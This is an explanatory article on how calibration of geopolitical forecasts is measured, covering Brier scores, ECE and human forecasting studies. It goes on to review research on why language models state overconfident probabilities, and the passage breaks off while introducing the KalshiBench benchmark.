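# Calibration and overconfidence of language models on geopolitical forecasting questions

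## What does it mean for a geopolitical forecast to be calibrated?

Geopolitical forecasting means assigning probabilities to political events before they happen, such as the fall of a government or the signing of a ceasefire. Intelligence analysts do this professionally, and psychologists have measured how well people do it since the 1980s. In the past few years, researchers have begun to ask the same kind of question of large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots, which will give a probability for almost any event a user names.

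Calibration is one standard for judging geopolitical forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated when events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on. The standard is the same for people and programs. Most of its vocabulary is older than language models, and much of it comes from the study of weather forecasts.

### One question and its score

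In September 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, opened a forecasting tournament on world events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses three years of the tournament, and its supplement lists the questions with their opening and closing dates. One of the first, opened on 7 September, was whether Silvio Berlusconi, then prime minister of Italy, would resign, lose an election or confidence vote, "OR otherwise vacate office before 1 October 2011". He was still in office at the deadline, so the question resolved as "no". On 8 November the organisers asked again, with a deadline of 1 January 2012. Berlusconi resigned four days later, so the second question resolved as "yes".

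The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If a forecaster gave 20% on both occasions, the September forecast scores (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 and the November forecast scores (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64.

We can't conclude that the first forecast was wise and the second foolish, because Berlusconi may have been in serious danger in September and survived by luck. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses it. Nobody can tell from that one battle whether the general misjudged the odds or was unlucky. An observer can, however, collect all the battles that generals rated at 70% and check whether they won about 70% of them.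 Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast.

Measuring calibration requires a fairly large set of forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 90% probability to each of 20 unrelated events will still see 16 or fewer of them happen about 13% of the time, and would then look overconfident by at least ten percentage points.

The wording of each question also matters, because someone has to decide afterwards what happened. IARPA first asked whether government forces would be involved in a "lethal confrontation" in the East or South China Sea by the end of 2011. When it asked again in January 2012, it changed the wording to a "significant" lethal confrontation and added a note about the word "significant". Two forecasters with the same view of the region could reasonably give different probabilities for those two questions.

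### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster who knows nothing about individual cases can easily be calibrated. Moore and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster in a city where it rains on half of all days, who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The geopolitical equivalent is to always forecast the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. If 5% of leaders lose office in a typical three-month period, a forecaster who says 5% for every leader in every quarter will be calibrated over the long run but will give no warning about any particular leader.

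The forecasts lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. (Meteorologists call discrimination "resolution" and calibration "reliability".) A forecaster can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, for example by putting 99% on every event that has a 75% chance and 1% on every event that has a 25% chance.

A forecaster is overconfident when their probabilities are closer to 0% or 100% than their record justifies, and underconfident, or hedging, when they are closer to 50% than it justifies. Both definitions apply at either end of the scale, so a forecaster who gives 5% to events that happen 20% of the time is overconfident, even though 5% is a low number. Overconfidence differs from overprediction, which means giving probabilities that are too high on average. Even a badly overconfident forecaster may not overpredict,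 because probabilities that are too high at the top of the scale can be offset by ones that are too low at the bottom.

### The formulas

For N forecasts, with pᵢ for the probability stated on question i and oᵢ for its outcome (1 or 0), the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A forecaster who is certain and right on every question gets a Brier score of 0, and one who is certain and wrong on every question gets 1. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. Some researchers use Brier's original version, which adds up the squared gaps for all possible answers, "no" as well as "yes", and so gives exactly double on a yes-or-no question. IARPA's tournament used the original version, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.5 on that scale, so readers comparing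 scores from two papers need to check which version each one reports.

Take events that a forecaster calls 95% likely and that in fact happen 75% of the time. Three times in four the squared gap is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and one time in four it is (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. The expected score is

0.75 × 0.0025 + 0.25 × 0.9025 = 0.2275

An honest 75% would have earned 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20 points by which the forecaster overstated the chance. This holds generally. If a forecaster states f for events that happen with frequency q, the expected score is

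(f − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when f equals q. Forecasters therefore cannot improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe, which is the main reason tournaments use this measure. The formula also penalizes overconfidence. Claiming certainty about these events would give an expected score of 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for each. Because the penalty depends only on the size of the gap between f and q, forecasts of 55% and 95% have the same expected score.

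Real forecasters use many different numbers. If one sorts their forecasts into groups by stated probability, the same reasoning splits the whole Brier score into three parts, a result that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, write it as

Brier score = VI − DI + CI

VI = ō × (1 − ō)

DI = (1/N) × Σₖ Nₖ × (ōₖ − ō)²

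CI = (1/N) × Σₖ Nₖ × (fₖ − ōₖ)²

Here ō is the base rate across all questions, fₖ is the probability stated in group k, Nₖ is the number of forecasts in that group, and ōₖ is how often the events in it happened. VI, the variance index, measures how uncertain the questions were. It is largest when half the events happen and does not depend on the forecaster. DI, the discrimination index, is large when the frequency of events differs widely between groups, and it lowers the score. CI, the calibration index, is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, and it raises the score. The split is exact when all forecasts in a group state the same probability and approximate otherwise.

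Because VI differs from one set of questions to another, a raw Brier score means little without it. The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing a forecaster with someone who always states the base rate:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score ÷ VI) = (DI − CI) ÷ VI

A positive value means that the forecaster did better than the base rate. The second form shows that this requires the forecaster's discrimination to exceed their miscalibration. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecaster, since nobody knows the exact base rate of a set of questions until they have all resolved.

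Research on language models more often reports the expected calibration error (ECE). Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, which put 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi to five models, gives the usual definition. One sorts the forecasts into B bins, commonly ten of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ_b (N_b/N) × |observed frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

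An ECE of 0.12 means that the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 12 percentage points on average. ECE has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from hedging, and errors in opposite directions within one bin cancel out. It is also never quite zero in practice. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who spreads 300 forecasts evenly over ten bins should expect an ECE of roughly 0.06 from chance alone.

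In a hypothetical example comparing the measures, four forecasters answer the same 100 questions, 40 of which resolve as "yes". The first gives every question the base rate of 40%. The other three split the questions into the same two groups of 50. In one group 35 of the events happen, and in the other 5 do. These three forecasters differ only in the probabilities they assign to each group.

| Forecaster | Probabilities stated | DI | CI | Brier score | Brier skill score | ECE |
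|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated | 70% and 10% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 95% and 5% | 0.090 | 0.033 | 0.183 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Underconfident | 55% and 25% | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.173 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The base-rate forecaster, who knows nothing about the individual questions, ties for the best ECE. The overconfident and underconfident forecasters both have an ECE of 0.15, but their Brier scores differ because squaring penalizes one gap of 25 points more than two gaps of 15. Both would be more useful to a foreign ministry than the base-rate forecaster, and far more useful if the ministry knew their habits, since it could read "95%" as 70% without losing any information. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, say that statistical correction can always repair reliability after the fact but cannot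 improve resolution. This is some reason to think miscalibration is a lesser fault than poor resolution. However, the correction requires a record of past forecasts and works only if the forecaster's habit stays the same.

### Two meanings of "confidence"

In a yes-or-no forecast, "confidence" can mean either the probability that the answer is "yes" or the probability that the forecaster's chosen answer is right. The two are equal when the forecaster answers "yes". If the forecaster answers "no" and is 90% sure, the confidence in the answer is 90% and the probability of "yes" is 10%.

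A forecaster can express the same forecast as a 10% probability that an event will happen or as 90% confidence in the answer "no". The Brier score is the same either way, as long as everyone uses the same convention. If the event does not happen, the first version scores (0.10 − 0)² and the second scores (0.90 − 1)², both of which equal 0.01. But if a scoring program misreads the 90% as the probability that the event will happen, the same correct forecast scores (0.90 − 0)², or 0.81.

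Nel's prompt could be read in two ways. Models had to answer "yes" or "no", then give a number from 0 to 100 for their confidence that the answer is "yes". They were also instructed to be calibrated, so that if they were 70% confident they should be correct about 70% of the time. A model that is 90% confident in "no" should write 10 under the first instruction but could well write 90 because of the second.

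Calibration can be measured on the probability given to "yes" or on confidence in the chosen answer, and the two measures can disagree even when both are computed correctly. Confidence in the chosen answer runs only from 50% to 100%, because a 30% chance of "yes" counts as 70% confidence in "no". For example, a forecaster might give 70% to events that happen 60% of the time and, equally often, 30% to events that happen 20% of the time. Both forecasts are ten points too high as probabilities of "yes". Measured by confidence in the chosen answer, the forecaster is always 70% confident and is right 60% of the time when answering "yes" and 80% of the time when answering "no". These average to 70%, so the forecaster appears perfectly calibrated despite a consistent bias toward "yes".

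People tend to overestimate the probability of whichever statement they are asked about. Friedman asked some national security officials a question such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the same question with the two groups swapped. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs, they added up to 110% on average, and the sum exceeded 100% in 244 of them. For events like wars and coups, where "yes" usually means that something dramatic happens, this bias leads to false alarms, and a calibration figure computed on the folded scale can miss it.

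### How well calibrated are people?

The best-known study of expert forecasts ran for almost 20 years, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported it in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. His basic method was to give each expert three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and have the expert divide ten points among them by likelihood (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). Tetlock then scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts.

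Tetlock gave the main result in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*: when experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. Expertise seems to have increased their confidence more than their accuracy. Moore and colleagues report from the book that overconfidence was 12% overall, but above 20% when experts made long-term forecasts inside their own field and about 3% when they made short-term forecasts outside it.

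The study was not designed to elicit participants' best forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues point out that there were no public winners or losers, and that Tetlock had to promise anonymity to secure the experts' cooperation. Many of the forecasts were also for events five or more years away, so feedback came late, if at all.

IARPA's tournament changed most of these conditions. Five research teams competed, and the winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Its forecasters were volunteers, mostly well educated but not chosen for knowledge of the topics. Nearly all of IARPA's questions resolved within a year, and it left out events it thought were less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Forecasters could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. The organisers computed a Brier score for each day's forecast and displayed the averages on a leaderboard.

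Moore and colleagues examined 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 of these people on 344 questions. They measured confidence in the second sense above, as the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely. Average confidence was 65.4% and the favoured outcome happened 63.3% of the time, a gap of about two points, though their summary puts overconfidence at 3%. The researchers had also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training in probability. Untrained people working alone were 4.3 points overconfident, compared with 0.7 points for trained people in teams. Working in teams mainly raised accuracy, while training mainly lowered confidence, and the effect of training lasted through the forecasting year.

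Forecasters were least calibrated when they claimed certainty. Events they rated at 95% happened 90% of the time, but events they called certain happened only 84% of the time. Their claims of certainty were least reliable soon after a question opened, when the most time remained for something unexpected to happen.

Moore and colleagues compare the forecasters with meteorologists, whose forecasts of next-day rain are a standard example of good calibration. They cite Brier scores of 0.14 for the forecasters in the last week of each question and 0.13 for the meteorologists. The calibration curve is better evidence for the comparison, because a Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and by the last week of a question the answer is often nearly known. But the half a million forecasts cover only 344 questions, each with one outcome, so a few surprises in world politics could have moved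 the curve noticeably.

These figures leave out the tournament's strongest performers. Each year the Good Judgment Project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and grouped them in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, by Mellers and colleagues, found no decline in their performance two years in a row, although some decline would be expected because part of any top score is luck. Tetlock and colleagues report that in the second year, the averaged forecasts of five teams of twelve superforecasters already beat the accuracy targets IARPA had set for the fourth year. Superforecasters did better than other forecasters on both calibration and discrimination, and they have since become the usual human benchmark for AI forecasting systems.

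Unlike tournament volunteers, the analysts Mandel and Barnes studied were forecasting for government decision-makers. The study used 1,514 forecasts from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 by the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Fifteen analysts made the forecasts, and managers reviewed them. In the internal versions of the reports, the analysts put numbers on their judgments, using a nine-point scale from 0 to 10 out of 10. Two experts from outside the division later determined what had happened.

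The average Brier score was 0.074. The base rate gave a VI of 0.240, while DI was 0.182 and CI was 0.016, so the Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes (0.182 ÷ 0.240). Mandel and Barnes estimate that the best forecasters in Tetlock's study explained about 20%. The Canadian analysts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of their forecasts.

What miscalibration there was ran in the opposite direction from Tetlock's experts. The analysts were underconfident, by 7.6 points on a signed index, and more so on questions that coders rated as harder or more important to policy. The finding for hard questions is unusual, since hard questions ordinarily produce more overconfidence. Mandel and Barnes suggest a professional norm of caution, which would come from having to defend each judgment to sceptical managers and clients. They also showed how far simple arithmetic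 could undo it. The transformation

t = fᵃ ÷ (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

pushes a probability f away from 50% whenever a is greater than 1. With a = 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%, the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. They chose the value of a on the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, and they advise other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own record.

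The Canadian result is hard to compare with the others. In a published reply, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) observed that 96% of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and that more than half earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, as would happen if many of the questions were easy. The coders who rated difficulty already knew the outcomes. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were also excluded because it was unclear whether the event had occurred, although Mandel and Barnes found that counting these as partly right or undecided raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

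In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and were able to code 2,013 of them. This time they translated verbal expressions such as "likely" into numbers. They again found very good calibration and discrimination, but also underconfidence, and they found no support for the idea that the skill was due to easy topics. Part of their evidence is that forecasts labeled as key judgments in the reports did no worse than the others. This only partly rules out that explanation, because an important question can still be easy.

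The Brier score penalizes a false alarm and a missed event equally if the errors are the same size, but governments do not consider them equally bad. An analyst who is wrong only once, about the outbreak of a world war, will still have an excellent score. Tetlock and Mellers raised this problem, which also applies to their own tournament.

Security professionals in general may not be cautious. Friedman has by far the largest body of data on this, with 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials. The officials came from more than forty countries and were studying at four defence and intelligence colleges linked to NATO members. Each official rated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Some statements were forecasts, but most concerned present facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

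Statements that the officials rated at 90% were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have gotten by answering 50% throughout. Statements with higher ratings were true more often, so the officials had some knowledge, but overconfidence worsened their score more than this knowledge improved it. They were even more overconfident when only the forecasts were counted.

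These were quick survey answers, given without research or help from colleagues, whereas the Canadian forecasts were finished work that managers had reviewed. The contrast is consistent with calibration depending heavily on the conditions under which people forecast and on whether anyone will hold them accountable for the result. Friedman's experiment is also consistent with this. A randomly selected group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, and then averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest. Friedman attributes 91% of that improvement to the group giving more cautious numbers.

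## Where does a model's stated probability come from, and why can it part from accuracy?

A language model produces a probability the same way it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next. Nothing in that process compares the number with a record of past forecasts. How well the number matches reality depends on what developers rewarded during training and how the user asks for it.

### From predicted text to a number

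Developers begin with pretraining. The model processes a vast amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The developers adjust it to reduce a penalty of −ln f, where f is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a token follows some passage with frequency q, the expected penalty for giving it probability f (and the alternatives their correct shares of the rest) varies with

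−q × ln f − (1 − q) × ln(1 − f)

which is lowest when f equals q. Like the Brier score, this penalty favours honest probabilities, so there is good reason to expect a pretrained model to be calibrated. However, it is calibrated about text. Exam questions in the training data usually come with the right answer, so for them calibration about text is close to calibration about facts. For an election that has not happened yet, no such text exists, and the model can only carry over patterns from earlier elections.

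Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good replies. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and developers train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. To make a reasoning model, developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and the model learns to write out its reasoning before it answers.

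Suppose a user asks a reasoning model how likely a prime minister is to leave office before 1 October. The model writes several paragraphs about the coalition, the polls and earlier crises, which become part of the text it uses to predict the next token. When it gets to "Probability:", it might give a 30% chance to the continuation "10%", a 25% chance to "15%", and smaller chances to other numbers. The software draws one of these at random, and the user sees "15%", which is called a verbalized probability. The 25% is the chance that the model would write "15%", not the chance that the prime minister will leave.

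Researchers disagree about what the "15%" reflects. The model may be imitating how people write about certainty. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes results that suggest this. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. All three work with a company that promotes a different kind of model.

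Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence that a model's stated confidence is more than imitation. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence in each answer. In one experiment, they copied the model's internal activations from the line break just after one answer to the same place in a different question. Activations from a low-confidence case lowered the stated confidence in a high-confidence case, even though its question and answer stayed the same, and the reverse swap raised it. The model had not yet reached the request for a confidence rating at that line break, so it seems to assess its answers whether or not anyone asks.

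This assessment reflected more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations after the answer explained 38%. Stated confidence also helped separate right answers from wrong ones, since a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time. The expected calibration error was 0.12. Three of the experiments gave similar results in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

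A model may have useful internal information about its accuracy and still state the wrong probability. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal signals for calibration and stated confidence are orthogonal, meaning that one can vary without the other. It also notes that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a user simply asks for a percentage.

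### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking for a number. They can ask for a "Yes" or "No" and read off the probability the model gives to the token "Yes". Or they can ask the same question 20 times and count the answers, so that 14 answers of "Yes" would count as 70%. These methods can give results that differ from each other and from the stated number. A model that would write "70%" if asked for a probability might answer "Yes" all 20 times, because "Yes" is the better guess each time.

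Token probabilities are often unavailable. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives this as a reason to use verbalized confidence, which works with any model that can write. Token probabilities are also hard to interpret when a model reasons before answering. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) points out that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" becomes very probable in the final answer. The token probability then mostly measures how likely the model is to repeat the answer it has already written.

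Evidence is mixed on whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, which concluded that stated confidence is less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence did slightly better in GPT-4o and two Llama models, and that token probabilities tended to be higher. But those models had reasoned before answering, so the problem with the letter C may explain the result.

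Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared the two measures on real questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and found that neither was clearly better. They judged both poorly calibrated. This is weak evidence about calibration as defined here, because they compared the models with Metaculus users' combined forecast, not with what happened. They also rescaled that forecast with a formula that turns 100% into 73%. Their token measure averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in the model's answer, so it reflected how predictable the wording was as well as how likely the event seemed. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

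Yuan and colleagues also tried grouping repeated answers by meaning, but on yes-or-no questions this nearly always left just two groups and added little. Repeated answers seem more useful when a question has many possible answers. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) studied problems with several valid solutions and found that combining answers by vote improved calibration considerably.

### What post-training changes

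The idea that post-training damages calibration became widely known through OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens A, B, C and D. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained version was much less so. OpenAI did not ask the model to state its confidence, although the result is often cited as evidence that chatbots state exaggerated confidence.

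Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured both token probabilities and stated percentages. They compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. Averaging their results across the models gives these figures:

| Version of the model | ECE of token probabilities | ECE of stated percentages |
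|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Post-trained, in chat format | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Post-training worsened the calibration of both token probabilities and stated percentages, but the stated percentages were already poorly calibrated in the pretrained models. A model with well-calibrated token probabilities can still state poorly calibrated percentages. The test of stated percentages was harsh, however, because the model had to rate each of four options separately, including three wrong ones, and nothing forced its ratings to add up to 100%.

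The researchers also tested the post-trained models without the chat format, which divides text into user and assistant turns. Post-training by itself added 0.13 to the ECE of the token probabilities, and the chat format added nearly 0.03 more. The increase varied greatly between models. The ECE of the largest Llama model rose from 0.06 to 0.11, and that of the smallest Gemma model rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

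Some kinds of post-training may harm calibration more than others. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, measuring each version's confidence by the spread of its answers. The pretrained version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that also had DPO. This is expected, because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use penalties that favour calibrated probabilities and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one family of models.

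RLHF has a similar weakness. Developers usually train a reward model to reduce

−ln σ(R(preferred reply) − R(rejected reply))

where R is the reward model's score and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on how far apart the two scores are. If people tend to prefer replies that sound sure, the reward model will learn to score sureness highly, whether or not the reply is right.

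In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor replies that state high confidence. They took two copies of the same reply and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the original data marked the reply as the worse of a pair. Language models trained with RLHF or DPO also gave mostly high confidence scores on a set of common-sense questions, while the versions before that training used more of the scale.

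They then retrained a reward model to reward high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. Language models trained with it had a lower ECE than models trained with the ordinary one, including when both groups were trained on prompts that asked for confidence. This is fairly good evidence that the reward model's bias causes some of the overconfidence, at least in the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models they used.

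Reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers, and these have a different gap. Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and is right with probability p. Its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A model rewarded only for correctness receives the same reward for an answer whether it states 60% or 99% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained models of 2 to 4 billion parameters under several reward schemes. In their tests on mathematics and reading questions, rewarding correctness alone generally produced the most overconfident models, while a scheme that added a Brier-type term produced well-calibrated ones.

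A reward that ignores confidence can't explain why these models err toward overconfidence rather than hedging. The most likely explanation is that they were already overconfident from earlier training and the reward didn't correct them. The same gap between confidence and accuracy would appear if a developer trained a model on past political events and rewarded it only for choosing the right side of 50%, because forecasts of 55% and 95% would earn the same reward.

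### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that a model also states more confidence in an answer because it appears to be the model's own. They showed each model a question with the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

On average, the six open models gave 18 percentage points more confidence to the answer in the assistant's turn when they replied with a percentage, and 27 points more when they chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high". For percentage replies, the gap ranged from under 2 points for the largest Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model. In the same test, GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, had a gap of 11 points. Calibration was generally worse for answers in the assistant's turn.

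The result is surprising because chatbots are known for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, which should make them more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models in effect treat having given an answer as evidence for it. But in the main experiment, the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would not have chosen. Labeling an answer as the assistant's was enough to raise confidence in it, so the effect is hard to justify as a reasonable inference from the model's own choice.

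The models' confidence was not coherent in either condition. Exactly one of the four options was correct, so the models' confidence in them should have added up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the total was about 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and about 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

These questions had known answers, and the effect may be smaller in forecasting. If a user asks directly for the probability of a coup, the model has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. The risk seems greater when the model first writes that a coup is unlikely and the user then asks how sure it is.

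### Hard questions and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Don Moore, a co-author, also led the analysis of IARPA's tournament. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

Overconfidence averaged nine points but varied widely between tests. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence and got 36% right. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, o3 stated 76% confidence and got 98% right. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people, who are most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

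The LifeEval test changes only the difficulty of the task, so it isolates the effect of difficulty better than a comparison of different tests. Each question gives a model the sex and current age of an American. The model guesses the age at which that person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability for any guess. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. The models were less confident on the harder version, but still far too confident.

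Some of this is a statistical effect that any imperfect forecaster would show. A model that said 80% on every question would look overconfident on a test where it got half the answers right and underconfident on one where it got 95% right. The nine-point average therefore depends on which questions the researchers chose. In one of their tests, for example, the models had to judge ready-made answers, about half of which were deliberately false. Likewise, a model can look more overconfident on one forecasting benchmark than on another just because the questions are harder.

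None of these tasks involved forecasting political events. LifeEval is the closest, since nobody can know when a particular person will die and the best possible answer is a good probability. If the pattern carries over, models should be overconfident on hard questions, such as which month a war will end, and underconfident on easy ones, such as whether a secure government will survive the week. The second prediction would fit the hedging seen in some forecasting systems. The effect could be larger in geopolitics, because a political question may look easy and turn out to be hard, while LifeEval makes the difficulty of each question obvious and life tables exist for it. However, the Canadian intelligence analysts were more underconfident on harder questions, so the pattern does not always hold, even in people.

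The study by Michael and colleagues also offers some support for the idea that models imitate human habits. People often give probabilities in multiples of 5%. Chat models did so in 91% of their LifeEval answers and reasoning models in 61%, while fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval. Their average ECE was 0.04, compared with 0.15, and the correlation between their stated confidence and the actual probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. Memorisation may explain part of this gap. In about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the written reasoning showed strong signs of using specific values from the life tables. But the two Claude reasoning models almost never did this, and on answers with no sign of memorised values they still had lower ECEs (0.04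 and 0.07) than any of the chat models.

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* found that, on problems with several valid solutions, longer chains of reasoning were associated with lower stated confidence. As the problems became more complex, models that reasoned at length became appropriately less confident, while those that reasoned briefly stayed confident even as they found a smaller share of the solutions.

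Other experiments have found the opposite. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning. The model had to supply the confidence levels that experts had assigned to statements about climate science. With no reasoning, its levels were 6 percentage points too high on average, and with 384 tokens they were 21.3 points too high. The experiment compared the model's answers with expert opinion, so it measured whether the model attributed more certainty to the science than the experts did, which is related to calibration but not the same.

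*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning, and found that deeper reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers. Moving from low to high reasoning raised ECE by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini but only 2 for Claude. People also report more confidence when they have longer to think, even if their answers stay the same. Wrong answers can show only the harm from rising confidence, because the same rise would improve calibration on questions a model gets right. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) also found that confidence grew faster than accuracy, but limits this claim to small models and problems built around a trap.

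These findings conflict less than they seem to. Comparing reasoning models with chat models mixes the effect of reasoning with other differences in their training, whereas the Gemini experiment changed only the amount of reasoning in one model. The effect also depends on whether reasoning improves the answers. Higher confidence is justified when a model works through a logic puzzle and finds its mistake, but when it lacks a fact that reasoning can't supply, more reasoning may only add arguments for its first guess. Many geopolitical questions are of the second kind, because the answers depend on decisions that leaders have not yet made.

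This gives some reason to expect longer reasoning to help less with forecasts than with puzzles, but the direct evidence is mixed. Yuan and colleagues compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, and the reasoning models came closer to the Metaculus users' forecasts. Nel scored forecasts against actual outcomes on Kalshi and reports that extra reasoning was associated with worse calibration.

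## How well calibrated are single models asked directly about future events?

In KalshiBench, Nel's benchmark of Kalshi questions, a model gets one question at a time, with no search tool, news or market price, and gives one answer. Nel reported severe overconfidence in all five models tested, but the paper's tables suggest that a scoring error produced much of the reported overconfidence.

### What KalshiBench reported

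Kalshi is a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Nel took a random sample of 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Sports questions made up 83 of the sample, politics 55 and elections 24, and only six were from the "World" category. The event happened in 121 of the 300 questions, so always answering "no" would have been right about 60% of the time.

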